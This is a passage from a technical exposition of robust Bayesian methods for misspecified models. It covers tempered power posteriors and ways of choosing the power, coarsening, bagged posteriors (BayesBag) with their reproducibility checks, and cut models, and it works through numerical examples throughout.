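| 70–30 split, squared error | About half effectively infinite, the rest shrinking like n^−0.63 | About half effectively infinite, the rest shrinking like n^−0.61 |

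An infinite power collapses the posterior onto the best-fitting value, leaving no uncertainty. The same rule can therefore discount one dataset and treat the estimate from another as exact, even when both come from the same source.

The 1/n entry arises because the missing variable raises the variance of the prediction errors from 1 to 2, while the model holds the noise variance at 1. Changing the power ζ can widen the predictions only by widening the posterior for the coefficients, whose variance is roughly 1/(nζ). That variance can keep making up the shortfall as n grows only if nζ stays constant, so ζ must shrink as 1/n. The log score is best when all 5,000 observations together carry the weight of about one or two, which leaves the coefficients very uncertain. Variance matching gives ζ = ½ for the same problem, so the observations would count as 2,500.

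Ray and colleagues also fitted three models to subsamples of US census data on the wages of 28,155 men. The fullest model predicted log wages from education, ethnicity, experience and the square of experience, and the other two left out either ethnicity or the squared term. For all three models, the leave-one-out log score selected an effectively infinite power, and SafeBayes almost always selected values close to 1. Neither rule selected a noticeably different power when the model was made worse, though even the fullest model is not necessarily correct.

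### Two thresholds for a shrinking power

If a rule makes the power ζ shrink as data accumulate, the posterior may no longer behave as the usual large-sample theory predicts. Ray and colleagues found that the posterior still becomes a narrow normal distribution around the best-fitting value if ζ shrinks more slowly than 1/n. They also found that ζ has to shrink more slowly than 1/√n for the posterior mean to be as good an estimate as the best-fitting value.

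The second threshold comes from comparing two errors. The prior shifts the posterior mean away from the best-fitting value by about 1/(nζ), while the sampling error in the best-fitting value is about 1/√n. The shift is negligible only if it is much smaller than the sampling error, which means that ζ is much larger than 1/√n. Proving the size of the shift required a new version of the Laplace approximation, which replaces an integral with a formula based on the integrand's peak, because the existing bound was too loose.

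Suppose 10,000 observations have standard deviation 1 and a sample mean of 1, and the true mean has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The standard error is 1/√n = 0.01.

| Power ζ | Effective observations | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Pull of the prior, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.990 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.30 | 9 |
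| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.71 | 50 |

Below ζ = 0.01, more of the estimate's error comes from the prior than from sampling. The posterior also widens, so its credible sets still include the sample mean, but the posterior mean alone is a poor summary. Ray and colleagues saw the same pattern in a logistic regression. As n grew, the gap between the posterior mean and the best-fitting value, measured in standard errors, vanished when the power shrank like n^−1/4, held steady at n^−1/2 and diverged at n^−3/4.

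Coarsening deliberately uses a power of about α/n, which is at the lower threshold, so the prior keeps its influence however large the dataset grows. Ray and colleagues show that there, for a standard class of models with matching priors, the posterior's limit belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior and need not be normal. Heavy coarsening therefore requires a more careful choice of prior than is usually needed with a large dataset.

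### Why good predictions don't identify the power

*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that in large samples the power makes almost no difference to predictions. If the posterior concentrates, its predictions converge to those of the single best-fitting parameter value over any fixed range of positive powers. The result doesn't require a correct model. It also holds for powers that shrink towards zero, provided nζ, the sample size times the power, still grows without limit.

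In the normal example, the posterior standard deviation of the mean is 0.01 with ζ = 1 and 0.1 with ζ = 0.01. A forecast of the next observation combines this uncertainty with the observation's own standard deviation of 1, so the forecast's standard deviation is 1.00005 with ζ = 1 and 1.005 with ζ = 0.01. A tenfold change in the claimed uncertainty about the mean therefore changes the forecast's standard deviation by only half a percent, which is too little to detect with a realistic validation set.

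Choosing the power to optimise predictions is therefore an ill-defined problem, and McLatchie and colleagues found that cross-validation often chose an extreme value. In small samples it mostly chose zero or infinity, even though the model was correct. They don't recommend an infinite power as a default. If a few tosses of a coin all come up tails, the best-fitting value gives heads zero probability, and any finite power would predict better. In their coin simulations, the power still affected predictions with 100 tosses.

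The theorem does not cover coarsened posteriors, as McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge, because these posteriors never concentrate. Choosing the amount of coarsening by held-out prediction is also unreliable, because the held-out data can contain the same corruption that coarsening is meant to ignore. If recording errors turn a fair coin's tosses into 51% heads, the held-out tosses also have 51% heads. A forecast of 0.51 then beats a forecast of 0.50 by about 0.0002 per toss in log score, so with enough held-out tosses the model gets its best predictive score without any coarsening.

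### A posterior for the power

Lee and colleagues find a way to treat the power as an unknown after all, by splitting the data. A training set x determines the power posterior for the model's parameter φ at each value of ζ. A calibration set y then supplies a likelihood for ζ, and Bayes' rule combines it with a prior on ζ. They propose two versions of that likelihood:

$$\int p(y \mid \phi)\,\pi_\zeta(\phi \mid x)\,d\phi \qquad\text{or}\qquad \prod_j \int p(y_j \mid \phi)\,\pi_\zeta(\phi \mid x)\,d\phi$$

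The product on the right scores predictions of one observation at a time, while the integral on the left scores the whole calibration set under a single shared φ. With a large calibration set, the integral measures how much probability density the power posterior places at the pseudo-true parameter, so it is suited to estimation.

Lee and colleagues reply that McLatchie and colleagues enlarge the training set until the power no longer matters, whereas they themselves hold the training set fixed and enlarge the calibration set, so that information about ζ accumulates. In their applications, the training set is often small enough for the power to matter.

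The estimation score matches the posterior's width to the error that the particular training set happened to make, as a version of their normal example shows. Suppose the model is correct, the true mean is 0, and 100 training observations average 0.1, which is one standard error off. With unlimited calibration data, the selected power is about 1. It would be about 0.24 if the average were 0.2, and about 4 if the average were 0.05. This matching is useful if the training posterior will be used as it stands, but it means that a low power in one analysis doesn't prove the model is bad. For the sensor readings, the target would be the pseudo-true 1 degree, so this method can't correct a wrong centre either.

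### A check that cannot tell powers apart

Zafar and Nicholls proposed choosing the power by a *posterior predictive check*, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. For each power on a grid, the analyst computes the log-likelihood of the real data at the posterior mean. The analyst also draws parameters from the power posterior, simulates a dataset from the ordinary model for each draw, and computes that dataset's log-likelihood at the drawn parameters. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with a lower log-likelihood than the real data. The analyst then chooses the smallest power with a p-value of at least 0.10.

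Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proved that this rule cannot work for linear regression with normal noise and a flat prior. If the noise variance σ₀² is known, the p-value is

$$P\big(\chi^2_n > \mathrm{RSS}/\sigma_0^2\big)$$

for every power, where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and χ²_n is a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom. Changing the power widens the posterior around the same centre, so the fit of the real data stays the same. Each simulated dataset is scored against the parameters that produced it, so its score contains only the simulated noise. The power has dropped out of both sides.

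For 100 observations with a true variance of 25 and an assumed variance of 1, RSS/σ₀² is about 2,500, while a χ²₁₀₀ variable is usually between 70 and 130. The check correctly rejects the model, but it does so whatever power the likelihood is raised to, so it can't be used to choose the power.

With an unknown noise variance and the usual reference prior, the result is stranger. The p-value then varies with the power but not with the data, because the RSS cancels from the comparison. The selected power is fixed by the sample size, the number of coefficients and the grid before anyone collects an observation, and it is usually the smallest value on the grid. In Le's simulations with 80 observations and three coefficients, the rule chose 0.1 every time. Its nominal 90% prediction intervals covered 97% to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from held-out selection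 or from no tempering. (With ζ = 0.1, 80 observations count as eight, few enough for the power to affect predictions.)

Le's proof doesn't cover informative priors or other kinds of model, and it doesn't affect Zafar and Nicholls's results on a complex model of changing word meanings. An informative prior makes the p-value depend on the data again, but this reflects a conflict between the prior and the data, which is not the same as a wrong likelihood.

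### A simple case where coarsening miscounts

Li and colleagues tested coarsening together with the plot meant to calibrate it. They drew 10,000 points from two equal-sized groups with skew-normal distributions located at −3 and 3, one strongly skewed and the other only mildly. They fitted mixtures of normal distributions and chose α at the corner of the plot. The coarsened posterior found three clusters, using two normal components for the strongly skewed group. For data in which both groups were strongly skewed, they count coarsening as a success in their discussion but again report three clusters in their calibration notes.

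By direct calculation, the strongly skewed group has a relative entropy of about 0.12 from its closest normal distribution, and the mildly skewed group about 0.002. The relative entropy for the whole mixture is the average of the two, about 0.06. If a third component removed 0.05 of this, then at α = 100 it would raise the log-likelihood by about 5, less than the complexity penalty of 6.9, so the method would favor two clusters. At α = 1,000 the gain would be 50 and the penalty 10.4, so it would favor three. Miller and Dunson's skew-normal test, which recovered two groups, used α = 100. The method can succeed on such data, but choosing α at the corner of the curve does not reliably give a value that works.

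*Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures* (2024) traces the problem to placing the tolerance on the overall density, which doesn't guarantee a meaningful number of components. Li and colleagues' alternative, the *accumulated cutoff discrepancy criterion* (ACDC), gives each component its own tolerance. For each candidate number of components K, the analyst fits the mixture and divides the data among the components according to the fitted probabilities. The analyst then measures the discrepancy D_k between component k and the data assigned to it, and adds up only the part above a tolerance ρ:

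$$R(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\; D_k - \rho)$$

The chosen K is the smallest one with the lowest total. In the skewed example, a single normal distribution for all the data has a discrepancy of about 0.88, while the two groups fitted separately have discrepancies of 0.12 and 0.002. Any ρ between 0.12 and 0.88 therefore gives two groups. The formula doesn't average the groups' discrepancies, so the mildly skewed group can't offset the misfit of the other.

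The analyst still has to choose the tolerance ρ. Li and colleagues recommend calibrating it on labelled data, or plotting R(K) against ρ and taking the first K that stays best over a wide range, which they acknowledge resembles Miller and Dunson's plot. ρ seemed easier to transfer between datasets than α. Accuracy peaked at the same ρ, about 1.16, on all six labelled blood-cell datasets, whereas the best α had differed drastically between them. On the six test datasets, ACDC matched the average accuracy of coarsening and took 2 hours instead of 30. A much older rule, which stops adding clusters once they no longer make the groups noticeably tighter, did better than both.

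## Bagged posteriors: averaging over resampled datasets

Coarsening requires the analyst to choose how heavily to discount the data, and no rule for choosing works in every case. Bagging avoids this choice by computing a posterior for each of many bootstrap resamples of the data and averaging them. The average, called the *bagged posterior* or BayesBag, includes both the model's usual posterior uncertainty and the variation in the posterior from one resample to the next.

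### One posterior per resample

Starting from n observations, the procedure has three steps.

1. Draw a bootstrap resample of M observations from the n.
2. Compute the standard posterior as if this resample were the real dataset.
3. Repeat K times, typically 50 to 100, and average the K posteriors.

$$\pi^*(\theta \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi\big(\theta \mid x^{(k)}\big)$$

Averaging the posteriors means taking their mixture, so if each one comes from MCMC, the analyst pools the draws from all the runs. Any program that computes the standard posterior will also work on a resample, so bagging needs no new algorithm.

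The idea comes from phylogenetics, the reconstruction of evolutionary trees. In *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2019) credit it to Waddell, Kishino and Ota (2002), who mainly wanted to speed up the choice between trees, and to Douady and colleagues (2003), who were comparing Bayesian measures of confidence with the bootstrap. Bühlmann proposed it independently in 2014 and named it BayesBag. He used a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new datasets from the fitted model instead of resampling the real one. In *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2020) point out that this gives little benefit when the model is wrong. The simulated datasets have the spread the model assumes, so they can't be used to detect that the assumption is false.

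### Where the extra width comes from

A draw from the bagged posterior can differ from the overall centre for two reasons. It differs from the centre of its own resample's posterior, and that centre differs from the average centre. By the law of total variance, the two contributions add:

$$\text{bagged variance} = \text{average posterior variance} + \text{variance of the posterior means}$$

The average posterior variance is the uncertainty that the model itself reports. The variance of the posterior means approximates how much the estimate would move if someone collected a new dataset, and it doesn't rely on the model's assumptions about noise. In the earlier notation, where A is the curvature of the log-likelihood and B the variance of its slope, the sum for a single parameter is about

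$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{1}{A} + \frac{B}{A^2}\right)$$

In the earlier normal example, the standard posterior from 100 observations has standard deviation 0.1, although the sample mean has standard deviation 0.5. If each resample also has 100 observations, the bagged posterior has variance 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, or standard deviation 0.51. Its nominal 95% credible set then covers the true mean about 95% of the time, compared with 30% for the standard set. In the six simulated datasets, the standard set missed the true mean five times, while the bagged set always contained it. Bühlmann's parametric version would have given a variance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, or standard deviation 0.14.

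Huggins and Miller prove that, for independent observations and a fixed number of parameters, the bagged posterior is approximately normal in large samples, with the same centre as the standard posterior and the variance given above. When M = n, this variance is at least the sampling variance B/(nA²), so in large samples the bagged posterior is not overconfident about the pseudo-true parameter.

The correction also adapts to each parameter, which a single likelihood power can't do. In the earlier two-parameter example, the standard posterior variance is 25 times too small for the first parameter and correct for the second. Bagging makes the first parameter's interval 2% too wide and the second's 41% too wide.

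### Updating on a distribution of datasets

Huggins and Miller use *Jeffrey conditionalization* to justify the seemingly un-Bayesian step of averaging posteriors over datasets that nobody observed. This is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating beliefs on uncertain evidence. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of being ill if a test is positive and a 10% chance if it is negative. The result is smudged, and the doctor thinks it is 70% likely to be positive. Jeffrey's rule keeps the two conditional probabilities and weights them by the doctor's new belief about the test, so the probability of illness is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

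For a statistical model, the posterior p(θ|x) takes the place of the conditional probabilities. If the analyst learned the true distribution p_o of the datasets, the rule would give

$$q(\theta) = \int p(\theta \mid x)\,p_o(x)\,dx$$

The analyst doesn't know p_o, but the observed data approximate it, and the bootstrap draws datasets from that approximation. Averaging the posteriors from bootstrap datasets of size M = n gives the bagged posterior.

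The argument explains the form of the average better than what the average measures. Someone who knew the distribution of the normal data would know that the mean is 0, yet q(θ) still has a standard deviation of 0.51. q(θ) describes the range of conclusions that analysts would draw from different studies of 100 observations with this model, so it measures reproducibility more than what the analyst knows.

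### Would a second study agree?

Huggins and Miller propose a test of reproducibility, the *overlap criterion*, that doesn't require defining the true parameter of a wrong model. Suppose two teams collect independent datasets and each reports a valid 95% set for the same quantity. Both sets contain the quantity with probability at least 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The sets overlap whenever both contain it, so they must overlap with at least that probability.

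In the normal example, the standard intervals extend 0.196 on either side of the sample mean, so two of them overlap only if their means lie within 0.392 of each other. The difference between the means has standard deviation 0.5√2 = 0.707, so the intervals overlap with probability 0.42. Two teams using the same model on separate samples from the same population would therefore contradict each other more often than not. The bagged intervals extend about 1.0 on either side and overlap with probability 0.995.

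The violation can arise even when every variance in the model is correct. Suppose a model treats 100 measurements per subject as independent, each with variance 1, but every pair actually has a correlation of 0.25. The sum of a subject's measurements, divided by 10, then has variance 25.75 instead of 1. By Huggins and Miller's formula, the standard intervals for the mean of this scaled sum again overlap with probability 0.42, however many subjects there are. The probability falls further with more measurements per subject, but for the bagged intervals it stays above the required minimum once there are enough subjects.

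Passing the test is weak evidence that a method is sound. Huggins and Miller note that a method that always reports the same fixed set passes. Nominal 95% normal intervals that cover the pseudo-true value only 76% of the time also pass, because they overlap with probability 0.9025.

### How large each resample should be

Larger resamples make the bagged posterior narrower. To match the sampling variance exactly, the analyst sets (1/A + B/A²)/M equal to B/(nA²), which gives

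$$M = n\left(1 + \frac{A}{B}\right)$$

If the model is right, A equals B and the best M is 2n. In the normal example, A/B is 1/25, so M should be 104, and the standard deviation falls from 0.51 to exactly 0.50. If the model overstates the noise, M should exceed 2n.

Huggins and Miller recommend M = n as the default. When the model is right, this choice at worst doubles the variance, and it doesn't require estimating A or B. An analyst who wants a closer match can use the standard and bagged posteriors to estimate the best M as n·v*/(v* − v), where v is a parameter's standard posterior variance and v* is its bagged variance with M = n.

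The same two numbers give a diagnostic, the *model–data mismatch index*. Its large-sample version is

$$I = 1 - \frac{2v}{v^*}$$

The index is 0 when bagging exactly doubles the variance, as it should for a correct model. It approaches 1 as the standard posterior becomes more overconfident, and it is negative when the standard posterior is too wide. If bagging reduces the variance, the index is undefined, which suggests a severe mismatch or a posterior far from normal. In the normal example, the index is 0.92.

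The index helps assess the posterior's width but not its centre. For the sensor readings, it is 0.82, which is a clear warning, but it doesn't show that the estimate is off by a whole degree. When recording errors turn a coin's 50% heads into 51%, the index is 0 because the recorded tosses vary exactly as the model predicts.

In Huggins and Miller's regression simulations with 50 observations and 10 coefficients, an undefined index typically meant that the prior made the true coefficients very unlikely or that the data couldn't separate the coefficients from one another. In almost every setting, the bagged posterior estimated the coefficients at least as well as the standard one. Its advantage was largest when the prior was far too strong, even with a correct likelihood. The exception was a dataset with heavily correlated variables, where bagging made the point estimates slightly worse but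 still put more posterior density on the true coefficients.

### Regressions and crime rates

To test the overlap criterion, Huggins and Miller fitted linear regressions to simulated outcomes that depended on the cubes of the variables. They generated 100 pairs of datasets in each setting and checked whether the credible intervals for predictions at 100 new points overlapped. The bagged intervals met the criterion at every point. The standard intervals often failed it, and did so more often as the numbers of observations and variables grew together. When the number of variables was fixed, adding observations reduced the failures or made no difference.

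Bagging also improved predictions when the model was wrong. Its average log score on new data was better than the standard posterior's by between 0.2 and nearly 10. When the true relationship was linear, the standard posterior scored better by at most about 0.2.

In their real-data example, Huggins and Miller predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 100 characteristics, using a prior that pulls most coefficients towards zero. The average log score on held-out communities was −5.4 for the standard posterior and −4.3 for the bagged one, so the bagged predictions typically gave about three times as much probability to the observed crime figures. They also split the data in half 50 times and compared the two halves. The bagged posterior met the criterion in every split, while the standard posterior failed it in the vast majority.

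Bagging also changed some of the conclusions. The standard posterior for the coefficient on upper-quartile rents lay below zero, while the bagged posterior had a sharp peak at zero and a tail of negative values. In some resamples the prior evidently removed the variable, so the apparent effect depended on which communities were in the data. A normal approximation with a corrected variance would not have shown this.

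### Choosing between equally wrong models

Model choice needs separate treatment because the posterior over a list of models can't simply become wider. Suppose the only candidate models for the fair coin are heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, with equal prior probability. They are equally wrong, so a reasonable analyst would want to stay undecided.

Standard updating usually ends up strongly favouring one candidate. Each head adds 0.405 to the log odds for 0.6, and each tail subtracts the same amount. The log odds therefore follow a random walk with no drift, and after n tosses they are typically about 0.405√n from zero. With 10,000 tosses that is 40.5, or odds of 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. In about 91% of such runs, the posterior puts more than 99% of its probability on one candidate, and chance determines which one.

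Yang and Zhu (2018) proved a result of this kind, which Huggins and Miller generalize, after biologists had noticed Bayesian methods giving near-certain support to contradictory evolutionary trees. When two models fit equally badly, the posterior probability of either one tends to 0 or 1 as the dataset grows, each with probability one half, so a second large dataset is as likely to favor the other model as the same one.

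A bagged posterior behaves differently because a small surplus of heads in the data turns into a surplus of tails in many of the resamples. For 10,000 tosses, the probability given to 0.6 is approximately as follows:

| Heads observed | Standard | Bagged, M = 10,000 | Bagged, M = 6,310 | Bagged, M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,950 | near 0 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 5,050 | near 1 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
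| 5,100 | near 1 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

With M = n, the bagged probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which is much less extreme but still depends on chance. Huggins and Miller prove that it converges to one half if M grows more slowly than n but faster than √n. The limit is one half for any prior that gives both models some probability, so this isn't a return to the prior.

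Bagging also helps when one model is somewhat better. Suppose the expected log odds in its favour are twice their standard deviation across datasets. In large samples, the standard posterior then becomes nearly certain of the worse model in about one dataset in 44. By Huggins and Miller's formula, the bagged posterior with M = n gives the better model a probability below 0.1 in about one dataset in 2,000. (They print a smaller figure, 7 in 100,000, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

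When one of the candidate models is correct, smaller resamples reduce the bagged posterior's support for it. Suppose the candidate probabilities of heads are 0.5 and 0.55, and 1,000 tosses give exactly 500 heads. The standard posterior gives the fair coin a probability of 0.99. The bagged posterior gives it 0.92 with M = 1,000 and only 0.66 with M = 178, which is n^0.75.

For model choice, Huggins and Miller suggest a default resample size of M = n^0.95, or n^0.75 when misspecification is severe and data are plentiful. They use a mismatch index of 0.3 as a rough dividing line. For parameter inference, they recommend resamples at least as large as the dataset.

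In one simulation, the outcome depended on the cube of variable 5, one of ten correlated variables, and the models were linear regressions on at most two variables. Two pairs tied for the best fit, variables 2 and 3 and variables 7 and 8. With large samples, the standard posterior concentrated on one pair or the other, each equally often across 50 datasets. The bagged posterior spread its probability over both pairs when M was n^0.95 or more. With M = n^0.75, it was much steadier and gave more weight to variables 4 to 6. Neither of the best-fitting pairs includes variable 5, which produced the outcome, so a bagged posterior that reliably split its probability evenly between them would still be misleading about the cause.

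### Whale family trees

Huggins and Miller returned to the original application using mitochondrial DNA from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus. They fitted five models of how genetic sequences evolve, four for DNA and one for amino acids. For each model, they found the smallest set of trees holding 99% of the posterior probability, then measured how much probability the sets from different models shared.

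With standard posteriors, the simplest DNA model had no overlap with three of the other models and 0.2% overlap with the fourth. The amino-acid model overlapped with only one DNA model. With bagging, every pair overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. Splitting the genetic data into halves and comparing each half with the other and with the full data gave a similar pattern. The standard posteriors often had little or no overlap, while most of the bagged ones overlapped by 21% to 56%.

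Posteriors can also overlap because they are very vague, so Huggins and Miller checked for this. The most flexible DNA model's standard posterior put 99% of its probability on two trees. The bagged posterior of every DNA model also gave those two trees substantial probability, so none of them was spread thinly over all possible trees. The amino-acid model's bagged posterior did not give them substantial probability.

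The mismatch index was 0.84 for the most flexible DNA model and 0.23 for the simplest. Huggins and Miller suspect that the low value understates how wrong the simple model is. Comparing index values is therefore a poor way to choose a model.

### The cost of many posteriors

Bagging multiplies the computing time by the number of resamples. Each whale analysis used 100 resamples, with eight chains of a million MCMC steps per resample, or 800 million steps in all. The runs are independent, so a cluster can do them simultaneously. Chains can also be shorter if they start from draws of the standard posterior. For the crime data, 25 resamples gave nearly the same results as 50.

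*Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) replaces each MCMC run with *variational Bayes*, which uses optimisation to find the closest distribution to the posterior within a simple family. The usual family treats all parameters as independent. This makes the fit fast but loses the correlations between parameters and tends to understate their variances.

Bagging brings the correlations back because the coordinates of the fit's centre vary together across resamples. Fan and colleagues estimate two means from pairs of measurements with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. With all variances and covariances multiplied by n, the correct posterior has variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, while the variational fit has variances of 0.75 and no covariance. The bagged fit, with M = n, has a covariance matrix equal to the sum of these two, with variances of 1.75 and a covariance of 0.5.

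Fan and colleagues suggest halving the bagged variances when the model is correct, but here that gives 0.875 instead of 1. Halving is exact only if the parameters are uncorrelated. Subtracting the variational variance gives the right answer in both cases.

In their simulations of this example, about 30 resamples were enough to match the credible regions from MCMC, even with 50 observations. They report that as few as five are often enough in other cases. When they fitted normal mixtures to data with heavier tails, the bagged fits matched the actual spread of the estimates better than ordinary variational fits or MCMC did.

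*Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (Wang, Fong and Frazier, 2026) avoids fitting a posterior to each resample. A *martingale posterior* replaces the prior and likelihood with a rule for predicting the next observation. The analyst uses the rule to simulate a long continuation of the data, then computes the quantity of interest from the extended dataset. Repeating this many times gives a distribution for that quantity. The distribution will have the wrong spread if the rule's predictions do.

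Wang and colleagues start the simulations from bootstrap resamples. They run 20 continuations from each of 50 resamples instead of 1,000 from the original dataset, so the total is unchanged. With a rule that assumed half the real variance, nominal 95% intervals for a mean had 77% to 86% coverage without bagging and 97% to 99.5% with it.

Their timings show that the method saves time when the posterior requires MCMC, but not when a formula gives it directly. In a regression with 200 coefficients and a prior that required MCMC, one bagged posterior took 23.2 minutes and one bagged martingale posterior took 28 seconds. With a simpler prior that allowed a direct formula, the bagged posterior took 0.09 seconds and the martingale version took 25 seconds. Bagging also slows the martingale posterior, which took only 0.79 seconds without it in the MCMC comparison. The number of continuations is the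 same, but the program sets up the simulation separately for each resample.

### A bias that every resample shares

Bagging measures how much an estimate varies between datasets, so it can't detect an error that is the same in every dataset. In the sensor example, about one reading in ten is faulty in every resample, so every resample's posterior centres near 1 degree instead of the true temperature of 0. Bagging widens the posterior, but far too little to include the true temperature. If two teams used such sensors, their bagged 95% intervals would overlap more than 99% of the time, and both intervals would exclude the true temperature.

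The prior can be the source of the shared error. Wang and colleagues simulated regressions with 250 observations in which 50 coefficients were active, meaning not zero, and a normal prior pulled all of them towards zero. They compared standard and bagged posteriors on 80 datasets, with noise that was either constant, as the model assumed, or uneven. The results for the active coefficients were:

| Coefficients | Noise | Coverage, standard | Coverage, bagged | Interval length, standard | Interval length, bagged |
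|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | constant | 0.905 | 0.915 | 0.73 | 2.77 |
| 200 | uneven | 0.787 | 0.924 | 0.73 | 2.84 |
| 300 | constant | 0.734 | 0.718 | 1.73 | 3.21 |
| 300 | uneven | 0.726 | 0.718 | 1.73 | 3.23 |

With 300 coefficients, the intervals nearly doubled in length and coverage stayed near 0.72. The 250 observations can't determine 300 coefficients, so the estimates also depend on the prior, which pulls large coefficients towards zero in every resample. Errors in positive and negative coefficients cancel, so the average error across coefficients was close to zero, which could hide the problem.

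With a prior better suited to the problem, under which most coefficients are almost exactly zero, bagging instead raised the coverage with uneven noise from 0.677 to 0.917 in the martingale version. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that bagging is not a universal correction.

Bagging also made the intervals for 200 coefficients almost four times as long, while raising their coverage by one percentage point. Large-sample theory predicts that bagging a correct model makes intervals only 41% longer. A likely reason for the difference is that a resample of 250 observations contains only about 158 distinct ones, fewer than the number of coefficients, so the coefficients are much harder to estimate from each resample than from the original data.

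A computational shortcut can also introduce a shared error. Fan and colleagues give an example with two equal-sized normal groups centred at θ and −θ, in which the variational method assigns each point wholly to one group. The estimate of θ is then the average distance of the points from zero. If the true θ is 1, this average converges to about 1.17, because points on the opposite side of zero from their group's centre are assigned to the wrong group. The bagged posterior concentrates at the same value, even though the mixture model is correct.

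Dependence between observations causes a different failure. If a machine records each of 1,000 readings ten times, resampling the 10,000 records one by one makes the estimate look about three times as precise as it is. Huggins and Miller's theorems cover only independent observations. For time series, they suggest resampling whole blocks but leave the theory to future work.

Unlike a coarsened posterior, a bagged posterior keeps narrowing as data accumulate. If recording errors produce 51% heads in 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, the bagged posterior from a flat prior has a standard deviation of 0.0022, so the true value of one half lies more than four standard deviations from its centre. When the model allows the fair coin only two possible probabilities of heads, 0.4 and 0.7, bagging with M = n reduces the odds for 0.4 after 100 evenly split tosses from 800 to 1 to less than 6 to 1. But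 the bagged odds rise to about 2,500 to 1 after 1,000 such tosses and about 10²⁶ to 1 after 10,000, whereas coarsening with α = 50 would have kept the odds below 28 to 1.

If the pedestrians avoid the footbridge out of habit, they do so in every resample of their detours, however many the delivery robot draws. With enough pedestrians, the bagged posterior also puts nearly all its probability on the bridge being unsafe.

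## Cut models: stopping a suspect module from influencing a trusted one

Coarsening and bagging treat all the data alike, but analysts often trust one part of a model and doubt another. In a cut model, the analyst estimates the trusted parameter φ from its own data Z, then carries the estimate and its uncertainty into the suspect module without using that module's data Y to revise φ. The delivery robot, for instance, would judge the footbridge from the strain gauges alone and use the detours only to learn about the pedestrians.

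*Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models* (Bayarri, Berger and Liu, 2009) uses teaching examples and three computer models to study how suspect modules contaminate trusted ones. WinBUGS and OpenBUGS, programs that build an MCMC sampler from a description of a model, already had a "cut" function to prevent such contamination. The OpenBUGS manual compares this function to a valve.

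### The feedback term

The joint model for both modules is

$$p(Y,Z,\theta,\phi) = p(Z\mid\phi)\,p(Y\mid\theta,\phi)\,p(\phi)\,p(\theta)$$

The standard posterior splits into a distribution for φ and a distribution for θ given φ:

$$p(\theta,\phi\mid Y,Z) = p(\theta\mid Y,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid Y,Z), \qquad p(\phi\mid Y,Z) \;\propto\; p(\phi)\,p(Z\mid\phi)\,p(Y\mid\phi)$$

The last factor is the feedback. It is the probability that the suspect module assigns to its own data at a given φ, averaged over the prior for θ:

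$$p(Y\mid\phi) = \int p(Y\mid\theta,\phi)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

This factor is large wherever the suspect module fits well, whether or not Z supports that value of φ. The cut posterior leaves it out:

$$p_{\text{cut}}(\theta,\phi) = p(\theta\mid Y,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid Z), \qquad p(\phi\mid Z) \;\propto\; p(\phi)\,p(Z\mid\phi)$$

The conditional distribution of θ given φ is the same in both posteriors. In the air pollution example, the analyst draws a plausible set of pollution levels from the monitor data, fits the health module as if those levels were known, and repeats this for many draws. Uncertainty about the pollution levels therefore makes the estimate of harm less certain, but the medical records can't change the estimates of the pollution levels.

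The BUGS Book's *Issues in Modelling* shows the difference on a straight-line regression. The values on the horizontal axis are measured as 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with an error of standard deviation 1.5. With feedback, the sampler moves the estimated true values to wherever the line fits best. The third, fourth and fifth come out at 2.90, 5.59 and 3.40, an order the analyst may know to be impossible. With a cut, the estimates stay close to the measurements, and the measurement error widens the band around the fitted line.

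Feedback still helps when the model is right. For example, The BUGS Book fits a growth curve to 27 dugongs (sea mammals) of uncertain age, and each animal's length is useful evidence about its age.

### Two sources, one of them biased

A small example, similar to those used by Bayarri and colleagues and Jacob and colleagues, shows how much damage the feedback can do. An accurate instrument takes 100 readings Z with expected value φ and sample average 0. A second instrument, with unknown offset θ, takes 1,000 readings Y with expected value φ + θ and sample average 1. All readings have standard deviation 1. The analyst gives φ a flat prior and, believing the second instrument is nearly unbiased, gives θ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The prior on θ is far too tight, because the true values are φ = 0 and θ = 1.

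Start with the feedback term. Given φ, the average of Y varies because of noise, with variance 1/1,000 = 0.001, and because of the unknown offset, with variance 0.1² = 0.01. So Y's average is normal around φ with variance 0.011, and its weight as evidence about φ is 1/0.011 = 90.9. The weight of Z is 100. The standard posterior for φ has

$$\text{mean} = \frac{100\times 0 + 90.9\times 1}{190.9} = 0.48, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{190.9}} = 0.07$$

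The true value, 0, is more than six standard deviations away. The tight prior on θ carries as much weight as 100 good readings, so the posterior splits the discrepancy of 1 almost evenly between φ and θ, and both estimates are wrong.

For the cut posterior, drop the 90.9. The trusted readings alone give φ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.10. For any fixed φ, the offset θ has a data weight of 1,000 and a prior weight of 100, so

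$$\theta\mid Y,\phi \;\sim\; N\!\left(\frac{1000\,(1-\phi)}{1100},\; \frac{1}{1100}\right)$$

Averaging over φ gives θ a mean of 0.91. Its variance is 1/1,100 + 0.91² × 0.01 ≈ 0.0092, so its standard deviation is 0.096. The true offset of 1 is within one standard deviation of the mean.

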